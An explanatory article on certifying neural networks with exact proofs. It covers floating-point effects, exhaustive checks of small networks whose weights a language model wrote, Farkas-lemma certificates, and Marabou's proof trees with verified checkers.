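# Exact proof certificates for neural networks, and what audit measurements can and cannot replace

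## What does it mean to certify a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using stored constants called weights, usually set by training. To certify a network is to prove that its outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a specified set. Industry also uses the word more loosely. For example, a regulator can certify a product after reviewing how a company built and tested it. A mathematical certificate covers only one network and one requirement, but it proves that the requirement holds without exception on the specified inputs.

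The idea comes from ordinary software. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for the factorial always stops and returns the right number. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and combined these facts into the full proof. Neural networks are programs too, so the same approach applies to them in principle. Researchers have compared neural network verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. The report on the latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), still describes the problem as open.

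### A fixed function in a particular arithmetic

After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function f that assigns an output f(x) to each input x. Albarghouthi's smallest example has a single input and computes max(0, 2x + 1). It multiplies and adds, then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces any negative result with zero. The input 3 therefore gives 7, and the input −2 gives 0. Larger networks chain thousands or millions of such steps.

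Mathematically, these are operations on real numbers. Computers almost always use floating-point numbers instead, which have a limited number of digits, and round any result that does not fit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the difference with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Double-precision arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1, but single precision gives 0 because it has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The order of the steps also matters, because subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives the correct answer even in single precision.

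One set of weights can define slightly different functions on different machines. Szász and his co-authors distinguish the theoretical network, which computes with real numbers, from the deployed network, which runs on hardware. A proof about the theoretical network need not hold for the deployed one. Most research still reasons about real numbers because, as Albarghouthi notes, problems in machine arithmetic take more computation to solve in practice. Readers of a certificate need to know which of the two networks it covers.

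### The specification and the input domain

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For some tasks it can be complete. Turing had a mathematical definition of the factorial to compare his program with, and a network that adds whole numbers has one as well. Nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat in a photograph, and Albarghouthi considers full correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning in general. What researchers do instead is specify part of the desired behaviour. The property they have studied most is robustness: take one image that the network labels correctly, allow every pixel to become a little brighter or darker, say by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and require the same label for every image that can result. Another much-used example comes from a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. If the other aircraft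 is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own is fast, then the network's score for doing nothing has to stay below 1,500. (A low score marks the preferred action.)

The input domain is the set of inputs that a claim about the network covers. In the robustness example, it is the set of all slightly altered versions of one image, which is infinite if pixels can take any real value. Engineers would often prefer a domain such as "every image the car's camera will meet". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that such a set usually has no precise mathematical definition, and that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. A proof then covers only those regions.

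The running example from here on is a much simpler network. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks whose weights a language model generated from plain-language specifications. One of them imitates an arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that calculates with whole numbers. It takes two 8-bit numbers (0 to 255) and performs one of five operations on them, such as addition or subtraction. The network has 21 inputs, two intermediate layers of 96 and 64 units, and 8 outputs. Only 626 of its 8,840 weights are nonzero.

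Its domain has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 members, so the specification amounts to a table with one correct answer for each. The specification must also settle what 200 + 100 should give, because eight output bits cannot express 300. If sums wrap around at 256, the answer is 44. The domain is smaller than the set of inputs the network can process, since twenty-one binary inputs allow 2,097,152 patterns. If sixteen inputs carry the two numbers and exactly one of the other five is switched on to select the operation, only 327,680 patterns represent a valid task. The network also produces outputs for the remaining patterns, but a claim about the domain does not cover them.

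A proof cannot correct a mistake in the specification. Bhattacharjee's group also certified a network that computes income tax to within a small error, and they warn that the certification would succeed just as readily with an outdated tax schedule as with a current one.

### Claims about every input and claims about one

Write D for the domain and S(x, y) for "y is an acceptable output for the input x". The claim that the network makes no error in the domain is then

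∀x ∈ D: S(x, f(x)),

where ∀ stands for "for every". It is a universal claim. Its opposite, that an error exists somewhere in the domain, is an existential claim:

∃x ∈ D: not S(x, f(x)),

with ∃ for "there is at least one". Exactly one of the two is true of any given network, domain and specification. The evidence they call for is nevertheless very unequal.

A single input can prove the existential claim. Albarghouthi takes the function x + 1 and the requirement that its output be at most 1 whenever x is at most 0.1. Setting x to 0.1 gives 1.1, which violates the requirement. Such an input is called a counterexample. For the arithmetic network, any pair of numbers that it adds incorrectly would be a counterexample.

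Proving the universal claim requires covering every input in the domain, either by checking each one, which is feasible for 327,680 inputs, or by reasoning about infinitely many inputs together. Verification software usually searches for a counterexample. The problem is satisfiable (SAT) if one exists and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, but an UNSAT result needs separate evidence.

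The competition's rules rest on the same asymmetry. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation and rerun its counterexample. Even this simple test depends on the arithmetic. In 2026 Ladner and his fellow organisers fixed a single software environment for the reruns and required each submitted input to lie exactly within the domain. Inputs that produced a violation only with an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earned full points but did not count as evidence against a tool that had reported the opposite. The organisers concede that the verdict can still depend on numerical details of the run very close to the boundary.

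### Certificates and the programs behind them

An exact certificate is checkable evidence that the specification holds for every input in the domain, with zero probability of error. It can be very short. Isac's group use a toy network with two inputs between 1 and 2, whose output is a sum of two ReLU outputs with positive weights. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the network's output cannot be −1 or lower for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

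For all but the smallest networks, people use a verifier, a program that searches for either a proof that the network meets the specification or a counterexample, an input that violates it. One example is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition and is given a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time, and both are legitimate results.

How far one can rely on a verifier's results depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only for true properties. Given the function x + 1 and the false requirement above, a sound verifier never returns "holds". A verifier is complete if it returns "holds" for every true property. If the condition in the same example were x ≤ 0 instead of x ≤ 0.1, the output would stay at or below 1, and a complete verifier would have to return "holds".

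Either property is easy to get without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and his colleagues observe that a counterexample search that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use conservative estimates. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes the "don't know" state that results when these estimates are too loose. Suppose a network's outputs never exceed 9, but the verifier can only show that they never exceed 12. It then cannot confirm a limit of 10, although the limit holds. The competition does not penalize such failures, but it heavily penalizes incorrect results. A correct result earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150.

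A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound on paper, and verifiers are large programs that mostly calculate in floating point themselves. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a proof checker, a smaller program that confirms a finished proof without searching for one. This only makes sense if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees of its own.

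Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, used Carcara, a checker for a standard proof format, to check proofs produced by their verifier, PICID. More than 99% of the proofs passed. On one query PICID had returned an unsound result, and the proof check identified the steps that might have caused it. Carcara calculates with as many digits as a proof requires, so it avoids rounding errors. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, so users still have to trust it, but its codebase is far smaller than PICID's. The team knows of only one checker for neural-network proofs with a formal correctness proof, and it lacks basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks.

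A statistical certificate, by contrast, is based on random samples and has a stated probability of being wrong. For example, it might state with 99% confidence that a network mislabels at most one in a thousand of the images a particular camera produces. Even if this is true, the network may still mislabel some images. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, states that the approach doesn't require access to the network's inner workings and extends to modern models with many parameters, provided that the sampling is appropriate. The paper also states that the approach gives up exactness and depends on how the sample was obtained.

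### An invented audit record

Suppose an auditor examines the arithmetic network without trying all of its inputs, and hands over the record below. The record is invented, but the size of the test is realistic. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors ran random tests of 20,000 inputs on several of their networks.

| Line | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Audited examples | 20,000 different inputs, drawn uniformly at random | The number of inputs on which the auditor ran the network and compared its output with the specification |
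| Errors found | 0 | The number of those outputs that differed from the specification |
| Coverage | 6.1% | The share of the domain that the audit examined: 20,000 of 327,680 inputs |
| Trace | 8 MB | The size of a step-by-step record of the computations, at 400 bytes a run |
| Output hash commitment | One SHA-256 digest | A short string that fixes the list of outputs, so that anyone can detect a later change to the list |

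SHA-256 is a standard function that condenses a file of any length into 256 bits. The totals for what an audit used or recorded include the number of examples and the size of the trace, along with quantities such as runs, time, operations or bytes.

Even if every entry in the record is accurate, the record does not prove the universal claim. The auditor never ran the network on the remaining 307,680 inputs, and one wrong answer among them would make the claim false.

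## How can a finite check prove a claim about every input?

The auditor in the invented record stopped after 20,000 inputs, although checking the other 307,680 would have taken only a few more seconds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the arithmetic network on every input in its domain in 4.5 seconds of processor time and found no wrong outputs. Such a run proves the claim for every input because it leaves none unchecked. The proof doesn't require any understanding of how the network works.

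### When enumeration is a proof

The simplest exhaustive check is a proof if it meets four conditions. The domain must be finite and explicit, so that a program can list its members. The program must run the network on every one of them. The specification must determine whether each output is acceptable. The check must use the same arithmetic that the network uses in operation.

For the arithmetic network, a short loop lists every possible input, and ordinary integer arithmetic gives the correct outputs. This doesn't work for photographs, because there is no full specification of the correct outputs and there are too many possible images to check. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels has more than 10²⁴⁰ versions.

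Engineers can sometimes make an infinite domain finite by changing the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) does this with trained networks for aircraft collision avoidance, whose five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) vary continuously. A rounding step is added in front of the network, so it only receives one of 860,672 grid points. Running the larger of the paper's two networks on all of these points took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network. The drawback of rounding is that the scores for each manoeuvre now change in steps as the aircraft move.

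A complete run can also refute a claim. At 98.54% of the grid points, the larger network recommends the same manoeuvre as the lookup table it imitates. The run finds all of the roughly 12,600 points where they disagree.

### The order of addition

The condition on arithmetic takes more work than the other three. Most neural-network software calculates in float32, the single-precision format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ only the even ones. That is why 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back down to 2²⁴, and adding a second 1 has the same result. If the two ones come together first, their sum is 2, and nothing needs rounding:

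(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Each unit of a network adds up many products, and the software chooses the order, usually for speed. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore define the output of a deployed network as a set containing every result that any possible order could produce. Running each input once gives only one result from each set, so a check can miss a wrong answer even if it covers every input.

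*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that exchange formats such as ONNX, which store a network's weights so that developers can move it between programs, lack the implementation details that a proof at this level needs. One remedy is to choose one implementation and run the check on exactly that one, as Jia and Rinard recommend. They limit their method to deterministic programs for the same reason. The alternative is to prove that the order of operations makes no difference.

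### A bound under which nothing needs rounding

Szász and colleagues say the gap between theoretical and deployed networks disappears only in the rare cases where the number format can represent every intermediate result exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues base a proof method on this exception in their preprint of November 2026. They rely on a standard fact about floating-point numbers and claim novelty only for its use in certification.

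Every float32 number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. For a given layer, one can therefore choose a grid (halves, quarters or something finer) on which all the products and biases lie, and count each of them in grid steps. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. Write Ŵᵢⱼ, x̂ⱼ and b̂ᵢ for the weights, inputs and bias of unit i as whole numbers on their grids. Theorem 1 concerns the sum of the absolute terms,

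Mᵢ = Σⱼ |Ŵᵢⱼ x̂ⱼ| + |b̂ᵢ|.

If Mᵢ is at most 2²⁴ for every unit in every layer and every input in a finite domain, then the float32 network computes the same function on that domain as the network in exact arithmetic, regardless of the order of summation.

Any partial sum, in any order, is a whole number of grid steps no larger than Mᵢ. Float32 can store it exactly, so rounding leaves it unchanged. The additions are therefore exact, and their order does not affect the result. A ReLU introduces no error either. The layer's outputs then lie on a known grid and become the inputs of the next layer, where the same argument applies.

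Take a unit with weights 3/4 and −1/2, no bias, and two inputs that are whole numbers from 0 to 255. On a grid of quarters the weights are 3 and −2. The largest possible sum of absolute terms is

3 × 255 + 2 × 255 = 1,275,

far below 16,777,216. With both inputs at 255 the unit's output is 63.75, or 255 quarters, but the calculation may pass through 765 quarters on the way there. This is why the theorem bounds the absolute terms and not the final result. The inputs of this unit could grow to 3,355,443 before the bound failed.

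The theorem also has assumptions about the machine. Every multiplication and addition must use float32 or a wider format and round to the nearest storable number. The machine must not replace very small results with zero, as some do to save time. The grid step must lie between 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in float32, and 2¹⁰³. The upper limit is 2¹⁰³ because 2²⁴ steps of that size reach the largest power of two in the format.

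For the arithmetic network the largest Mᵢ is 1,279, so the 4.5-second check could use exact integers, and the theorem extends its result to float32. Guessing the size of these sums is risky. For a network that computes the day of the week, the team had predicted whole numbers below 2¹⁰ but found sums of up to 1.3 million. The largest sum was still below the bound by a factor of about 13.

### An error margin for other weights

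A weight of 0.01 defeats this method. The nearest float32 number is 5,368,709 divided by 2²⁹, so on the required grid the weight already counts as 5,368,709 steps, and multiplying it by 4 exceeds the bound. For such networks Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how large the rounding error can become. Their Lemma 1 starts with an error of ε₀ = 0 at the input and updates it at each layer ℓ:

ε_ℓ = |W_ℓ| ε_{ℓ−1} + γ (|W_ℓ| (|h_{ℓ−1}| + ε_{ℓ−1}) + |b_ℓ|).

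Here W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and h_{ℓ−1} is the exact output of the previous layer. The factor γ is slightly more than n × 2⁻²⁴ for a unit that adds n terms. The first term on the right is the error from earlier layers after it passes through the weights, and the second is this layer's new rounding error if the terms are added in the worst possible order. If the exact output is further from a decision threshold than the final ε, rounding cannot change the decision.

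One of the team's networks converts Roman numerals into numbers. Its output only has to round to the right whole number, so it can be off by up to 0.5. Its total error, including rounding in the arithmetic, is at most 0.0088 for all 3,999 numerals in the domain. For the tax network, the certificate is a bound in dollars. The network stays within $0.021 of the tax schedule in exact arithmetic, and rounding raises the certified bound to $1.90. When the team ran it at every whole dollar up to $2 million, with the arithmetic done in one fixed order, the largest error was $0.18. The certified bound is about ten times larger because it covers every order of arithmetic and also incomes between whole dollars. There are infinitely many such incomes, but the error and its bound follow straight lines between known breakpoints, so checking the breakpoints is enough.

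### Settings that void the theorem

Common ways of speeding up a network break the assumptions of Theorem 1. TF32, a mode of Nvidia's matrix units, shortens float32 inputs before multiplying them. "Autocast" switches parts of the calculation to a 16-bit format (float16 or bfloat16). Fast-math compiler options may rearrange sums and compute them in lower precision. The Winograd and Fourier methods for convolution (the sliding-window operation in image networks) produce different intermediate values from those in the proof.

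Rounding is a problem on the same hardware. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that the matrix units (tensor cores) of the A100, a data-centre chip, cut off surplus digits by default in TF32-type mode instead of rounding to nearest. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that accumulation in the tensor cores it tested matches none of the standard rounding modes, including the rounding towards zero that earlier tests had reported. The A100's double-precision unit does follow the standard, rounding to nearest by default.

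A network may still be correct when the theorem no longer applies to it. Float16 can store every whole number up to 2,048, which covers the arithmetic network's sums of up to 1,279. Bfloat16 can store every whole number only up to 256, so it can't represent all of those sums exactly. A certificate therefore has to state the permitted settings, and whoever deploys the network has to keep to them.

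### Inputs that share a case

A domain can be too large to enumerate and still have few enough distinct cases to check. The routing network chooses an output port for a 32-bit address, so it has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. Its weights are zero for 12 of the 32 bits, so those bits cannot affect the output. The check therefore covers the 2²⁰ patterns of the other 20 bits, about a million, and takes 23 seconds. For the check to prove the claim for every address, the correct port must not depend on the 12 ignored bits either, and it doesn't, because no route in the table uses more than 20 bits of an address.

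The check found an error in only one network, the calendar network, which computes the day of the week for every date from 1600 to 2399. The language model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5. This made every answer wrong by one day, so the check counted zero correct dates. Correcting the constant made the network exact. This is weak evidence for exhaustive checking, since testing a single date would have exposed the mistake. Errors that affect few inputs are better evidence, because random tests can miss them. In a separate experiment, random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of 567 deliberately introduced faults.

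### From inputs to reachable states

The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the Luhn rule uses to catch typing errors. The rule doubles every second digit, replaces any two-digit result with the sum of its digits, and requires the total to be divisible by 10. At the speed of the arithmetic network's check, running a network on all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits would take more than 4,000 years, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified their Luhn network in about a tenth of a second.

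The program follows the calculation digit by digit and merges strings that lead to the same intermediate state. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to the total, so sixteen digits give one of 145 possible totals, from 0 to 144. The hidden units of the written network all use the same input weights and depend on the digits only through this total, so two strings with equal totals produce the same output. The rule also gives them the same verdict. The program starts from zero, adds each of the ten possible digits to each total it has reached, and keeps only the distinct results, which takes about 11,000 additions. It then compares the network with the rule for each of the 145 final totals.

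The same idea works when inputs have no maximum length. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. The team's gene finder processes DNA in groups of three letters, of which there are 64. A search from its starting state found only 3 reachable states, and all 192 combinations of a state and a group led to one of those three states and gave the correct output. The network therefore never leaves these states and is correct on DNA strings of any length, provided the reading starts at the first letter.

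Reachable states also matter when the specification covers a whole sequence of events. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write networks that steer a simulated taxi, then used a model checker, a program that builds every state the taxi can reach under a given network, up to 16,496 states in these tests. One requirement was to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. After an attempted repair, one network chose an optimal action in a larger share of states, 98.4%, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. Another network chose optimally in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with certainty, because its mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. The share of optimal actions over all states is therefore a poor guide to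 what happens on the taxi's actual route.

These results are not quite exact certificates, because the model checker computes probabilities to within a small numerical error. They also apply only to the task that Gross modelled. For example, of six networks written for two jobs, two had probability 0 of completing a third.

### One local check for graphs of every size

No enumeration can cover all graphs, because a graph can have any number of nodes. The shortest-path network avoids the problem by applying the same small calculation at every node in every round. Its task is to find each node's distance from a source when every edge has a whole-number length from 1 to 5. Each node stores a closeness c between 0 and 4,096. The source starts at 4,096 and all other nodes at 0. In each round, a node subtracts the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's closeness, takes the largest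 result, m, and replaces c with

F(c, m) = relu(c) + relu(m − c).

If m is larger than c, the second term raises the result to m. Otherwise the second term is zero and the result is c. So F should always return the larger of the two numbers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed this for all 16.8 million pairs of values that can occur.

The computer checks the update, and the rest of the proof is an ordinary induction on paper, which shows that each round preserves this property: after t rounds, a node's closeness equals 4,096 minus the length of the shortest path to it with at most t edges, or 0 if there is no such path or it is too long. This holds at the start, when only the source has a path, of length zero. Suppose it holds after t rounds. A shortest path with at most t + 1 edges either has at most t edges, in which case the node already stores the right value, or arrives through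 a neighbour, in which case m contains the right value. The larger of the two is therefore correct after t + 1 rounds. In a graph with n nodes, a shortest path needs at most n − 1 edges, so n − 1 rounds are enough.

The proof also shows where the network stops working. The output is 4,096 minus the closeness and cannot exceed 4,096, so the network is correct exactly when the true distance is at most 4,096. On a chain of edges of length 1, the first wrong node should be number 4,097. On a chain of edges of length 5, it should be number 820, at distance 4,100. The team logged both predictions before running the network, and both were right, though the log has no outside timestamp. Earlier tests found no errors, and could not have found any, because they used graphs of up to 200 nodes, where no shortest path is longer than 199 × 5 = 995. In float16 the network fails at the first node on either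 chain, because that format cannot store 4,095 or 4,091.

For a similar network that computes distances in mazes, checking only 80 local cases covers grids of every size. But its running totals grow with each step, so the float32 guarantee ends after 1,398,101 steps.

Training can also give guarantees for graphs of every size, but weaker ones. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that K + 1 well-chosen training examples are enough for a network to learn K rounds of the same shortest-path method on arbitrarily large graphs. If the training loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, the network's error is at most ε × (distance + 1). With ε = 0.1, the network's answer for a true distance of 100 could be off by up to 10.1.

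### The range of networks covered

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of their 15 networks as exact, including the corrected calendar, and certified that the tax network stays within its error bound. They describe the 15 as case studies, not a sample for estimating a success rate. They also had fresh sessions of one language model write networks for 30 new specifications, and 25 were exact at the first attempt. The other five were for tax schedules, and all were within $0.11 of the correct tax at every whole dollar in one fixed run. The 30 specifications came from only four families of task, so these results give little indication of how well the method would work on other tasks.

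These networks are all small and have unusually simple weights. The largest has 194,618 weights, of which 2,337 are nonzero, and the shortest-path network has 11 nonzero weights. Language models seem to write weights this way in general. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers, the type of network behind language models, whose weights were written by a language model. 99% of their parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Weights from ordinary training tend to use all the digits the number format allows, so they pose the same difficulty as the weight of 0.01.

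Spec2Weights did not certify any transformer, even a written one. Theorem 1 covers only multiplication, addition, ReLU and maxima, but transformers also calculate exponentials, whose results rarely fall on a convenient grid.

A finite check can prove a claim about every input to a trained network if its designers restrict the network to a finite set of states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built networks with this restriction that imitate classic algorithms, which allowed them to prove the learned algorithms correct for any test data. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a network, extracts a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and checks that model for exact agreement with the target algorithm. The resulting certificate applies to the extracted model, and extending it to the network itself requires further assumptions.

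These methods also require an exact specification, and someone who has one can usually write an ordinary program instead. Bhattacharjee's team concede that a program is simpler for a stand-alone rule, but they see a use for certified networks on hardware that runs only networks, or in larger models that combine learned and exact parts.

A complete check can also certify a network against a wrong specification, as with the outdated tax schedule. The thresholds for the 2024 tax network were originally written from memory. The team later compared all 14 with the tax authority's announcement and found them correct, but the certificate would have looked the same if they had been wrong. For the 30 new tasks, the same model family produced the specifications, the scoring program and the networks, so a misunderstanding common to all three could have gone unnoticed.

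## How is a proof made when the inputs form a continuum?

The tax network already had infinitely many possible inputs, because an income can fall anywhere between two whole dollars. It could still be certified because its error is linear between known breakpoints. An exact proof needs a finite number of cases that together cover the domain, but a single case can contain infinitely many inputs.

### Regions on which a network is linear

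The inputs to a ReLU network can be divided into cases according to which ReLUs are active. A ReLU is active when its own input is positive, and it then passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Within each case, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each output is a linear function of the network's inputs plus a constant.

Each phase corresponds to one linear inequality, so the inputs that share a combination of phases form a region with flat sides. With one input the regions are intervals, and with two they are polygons. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ of these regions, and usually fewer, because some combinations are impossible. For example, relu(x − 1) can't be active while relu(x) is inactive.

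### A proof with two cases

The network y = relu(x) + relu(−x) computes the absolute value of x. The claim to prove is that y is at most 1 for every real x in [−1, 1]. Testing x in steps of 0.001 would cover 2,001 inputs and leave infinitely many untested.

Suppose the claim is false. Then some input gives an output above 1, so y ≥ 1 + d for some positive number d.

If x ≥ 0, the second term is zero and y = x. This gives two inequalities:

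0 ≤ 1 − x, because x is at most 1

0 ≤ x − 1 − d, because y equals x and is at least 1 + d

Multiply each of them by 1 and add them. The x cancels, which leaves 0 ≤ −d. This is impossible, because d is positive.

If x ≤ 0, the first term is zero and y = −x. The inequalities are now:

0 ≤ 1 + x, because x is at least −1

0 ≤ −x − 1 − d, because y equals −x and is at least 1 + d

With multipliers 1 and 1, the sum is again 0 ≤ −d. Every x in the domain belongs to at least one of the two cases, so the claim is true. Two ReLUs have four combinations of phases, but the other two, both active and both inactive, occur only at x = 0, which the two cases already include.

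The number d is there because the output reaches the limit of exactly 1 at x = 1, so a search for outputs of "at least 1" would succeed. The multipliers don't depend on d, so one proof rules out every violation, however small.

### Farkas' lemma

The multipliers were easy to guess here. A larger network can have hundreds of equations and inequalities in each case, but Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear systems, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution.

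Let p₁, …, p_K be linear expressions that must equal zero, and q₁, …, q_M linear expressions that must be at least zero. Then exactly one of the following is true:

- Some values of the variables meet all of these requirements.
- There are multipliers λ₁, …, λ_K and non-negative multipliers μ₁, …, μ_M for which λ₁p₁ + … + λ_K p_K + μ₁q₁ + … + μ_M q_M is a negative constant.

Both cannot be true, because if some values met all the requirements, every p would be zero and no q would be negative, so the sum could not be negative. This half of the lemma is enough to trust a certificate. The other half is that every system without a solution has a certificate. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of only the first half, because the checker's correctness does not depend on the second.

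The multipliers are the certificate. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

### Proof trees in Marabou

Marabou is a verifier built around Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear equations with upper and lower bounds on the variables. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to write out a proof whenever it finds no counterexample. They knew of no earlier neural-network verifier that did this.

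Marabou first ignores the ReLUs and uses Simplex to look for a solution to the linear part of the problem. If there is none, the property holds. If Simplex finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLUs, it is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks one ReLU, splits the problem into two, one for each phase, and repeats the procedure on both. The splits form a tree, and the property holds if the linear part has no solution at any leaf. Marabou doesn't need a leaf for every linear region, because a leaf that fixes the phases of three ReLUs covers all regions with those phases.

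Isac and his co-authors illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs. It computes b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = relu(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = relu(b₂), and outputs y = f₂. The first input lies between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so Marabou searches for an input that puts y in that range. The proof tree has three leaves.

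| Leaf | Bound used from the split | Stored proof | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b₁ ≤ 0 | Vector (−1, 0, 0) | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ must be 0 but is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First active, second inactive | f₂ = 0 | The name of the variable f₂ | f₂ must be at least 0.25 |
| Both active | b₂ ≥ 0 | Vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ must be 0 but is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

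Each vector contains one multiplier per equation. In the last leaf, the network gives the equations x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 and f₂ − y = 0, and the two splits give b₁ − f₁ = 0 and b₂ − f₂ = 0. Because these are equations, their multipliers may be negative. The inequalities are used afterwards, as bounds on the variables. The sum is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. A small rounding error in a multiplier doesn't invalidate the proof as long as this largest value stays below zero.

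A proof checker goes through the tree from the root. It confirms that the root matches the query and that the two branches of every split are the two phases of a ReLU in the query. It updates the bounds along the way, and at each leaf it calculates the weighted sum and confirms that the sum is negative. It doesn't have to run Simplex, choose which ReLU to split, or do any division.

### Bound-tightening lemmas

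Every split can double the work that remains, so verifiers try to avoid splits by deducing tighter bounds. Many deductions use only the equations. In the example, b₁ = x₁ − x₂ must be at least 2 − 1 = 1. A run can include many thousands of these deductions, and storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory. Marabou instead stores two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound, and overwrites a vector whenever its bound improves.

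Other deductions use the ReLU itself, and no combination of linear equations can express them. Marabou stores these as lemmas. In the example, f₁ is never negative, so b₂ = −2f₁ is at most 0. A ReLU whose input is at most 0 outputs 0, so f₂ is 0, but the query requires it to be at least 0.25. The lemma is the step from b₂ ≤ 0 to f₂ = 0. Its proof is a vector showing that b₂ ≤ 0, together with the name of the ReLU rule, which must be on the checker's predetermined list. With this lemma, the example needs no splits.

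### The first evaluation, on aircraft networks

In 2022 Isac and colleagues tested proof production on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of phases. They checked four properties per network, 180 queries in all, and Marabou returned that the property held in 113 of them. Together, the 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 each on average.

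The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. One rejected leaf makes a proof incomplete, and the 77 were spread over 16 queries, so 97 of the 113 queries (86%) had a proof that passed in full. The team then gave the rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed Marabou's verdict on each leaf in under 20 seconds, although Marabou's proofs of those verdicts had been wrong.

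Writing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than finding it. But some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds could not yet produce proofs, so the team switched them off. The 5.7% probably doesn't include the time lost by switching them off.

### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker was a C++ program that calculated in floating point, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin's team wrote a new checker that calculates with unlimited precision. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, so the program they run is the one they prove theorems about.

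The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, the query at its root has no solution. The proof works up from the leaves. At a leaf, the theorem follows from the first half of Farkas' lemma. At a split, any solution of the query would also solve one of its two branches, because a ReLU has only two phases, so if neither branch has a solution, the query has none.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between vehicles and one with 32 that steers a robot. Marabou produced 506 proofs, and the team evaluated the 456 that were smaller than 5 MB. The Imandra checker accepted all of them, as did Marabou's own checker, but their speeds were very different:

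| Average time per query | Vehicle collisions (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker took more than four times as long as the search, although checking is supposed to be easier. Desmartin's team attribute this mainly to the exact arithmetic and to its use of simple lists, which are easy to prove theorems about but slow. They expect better data structures to speed it up.

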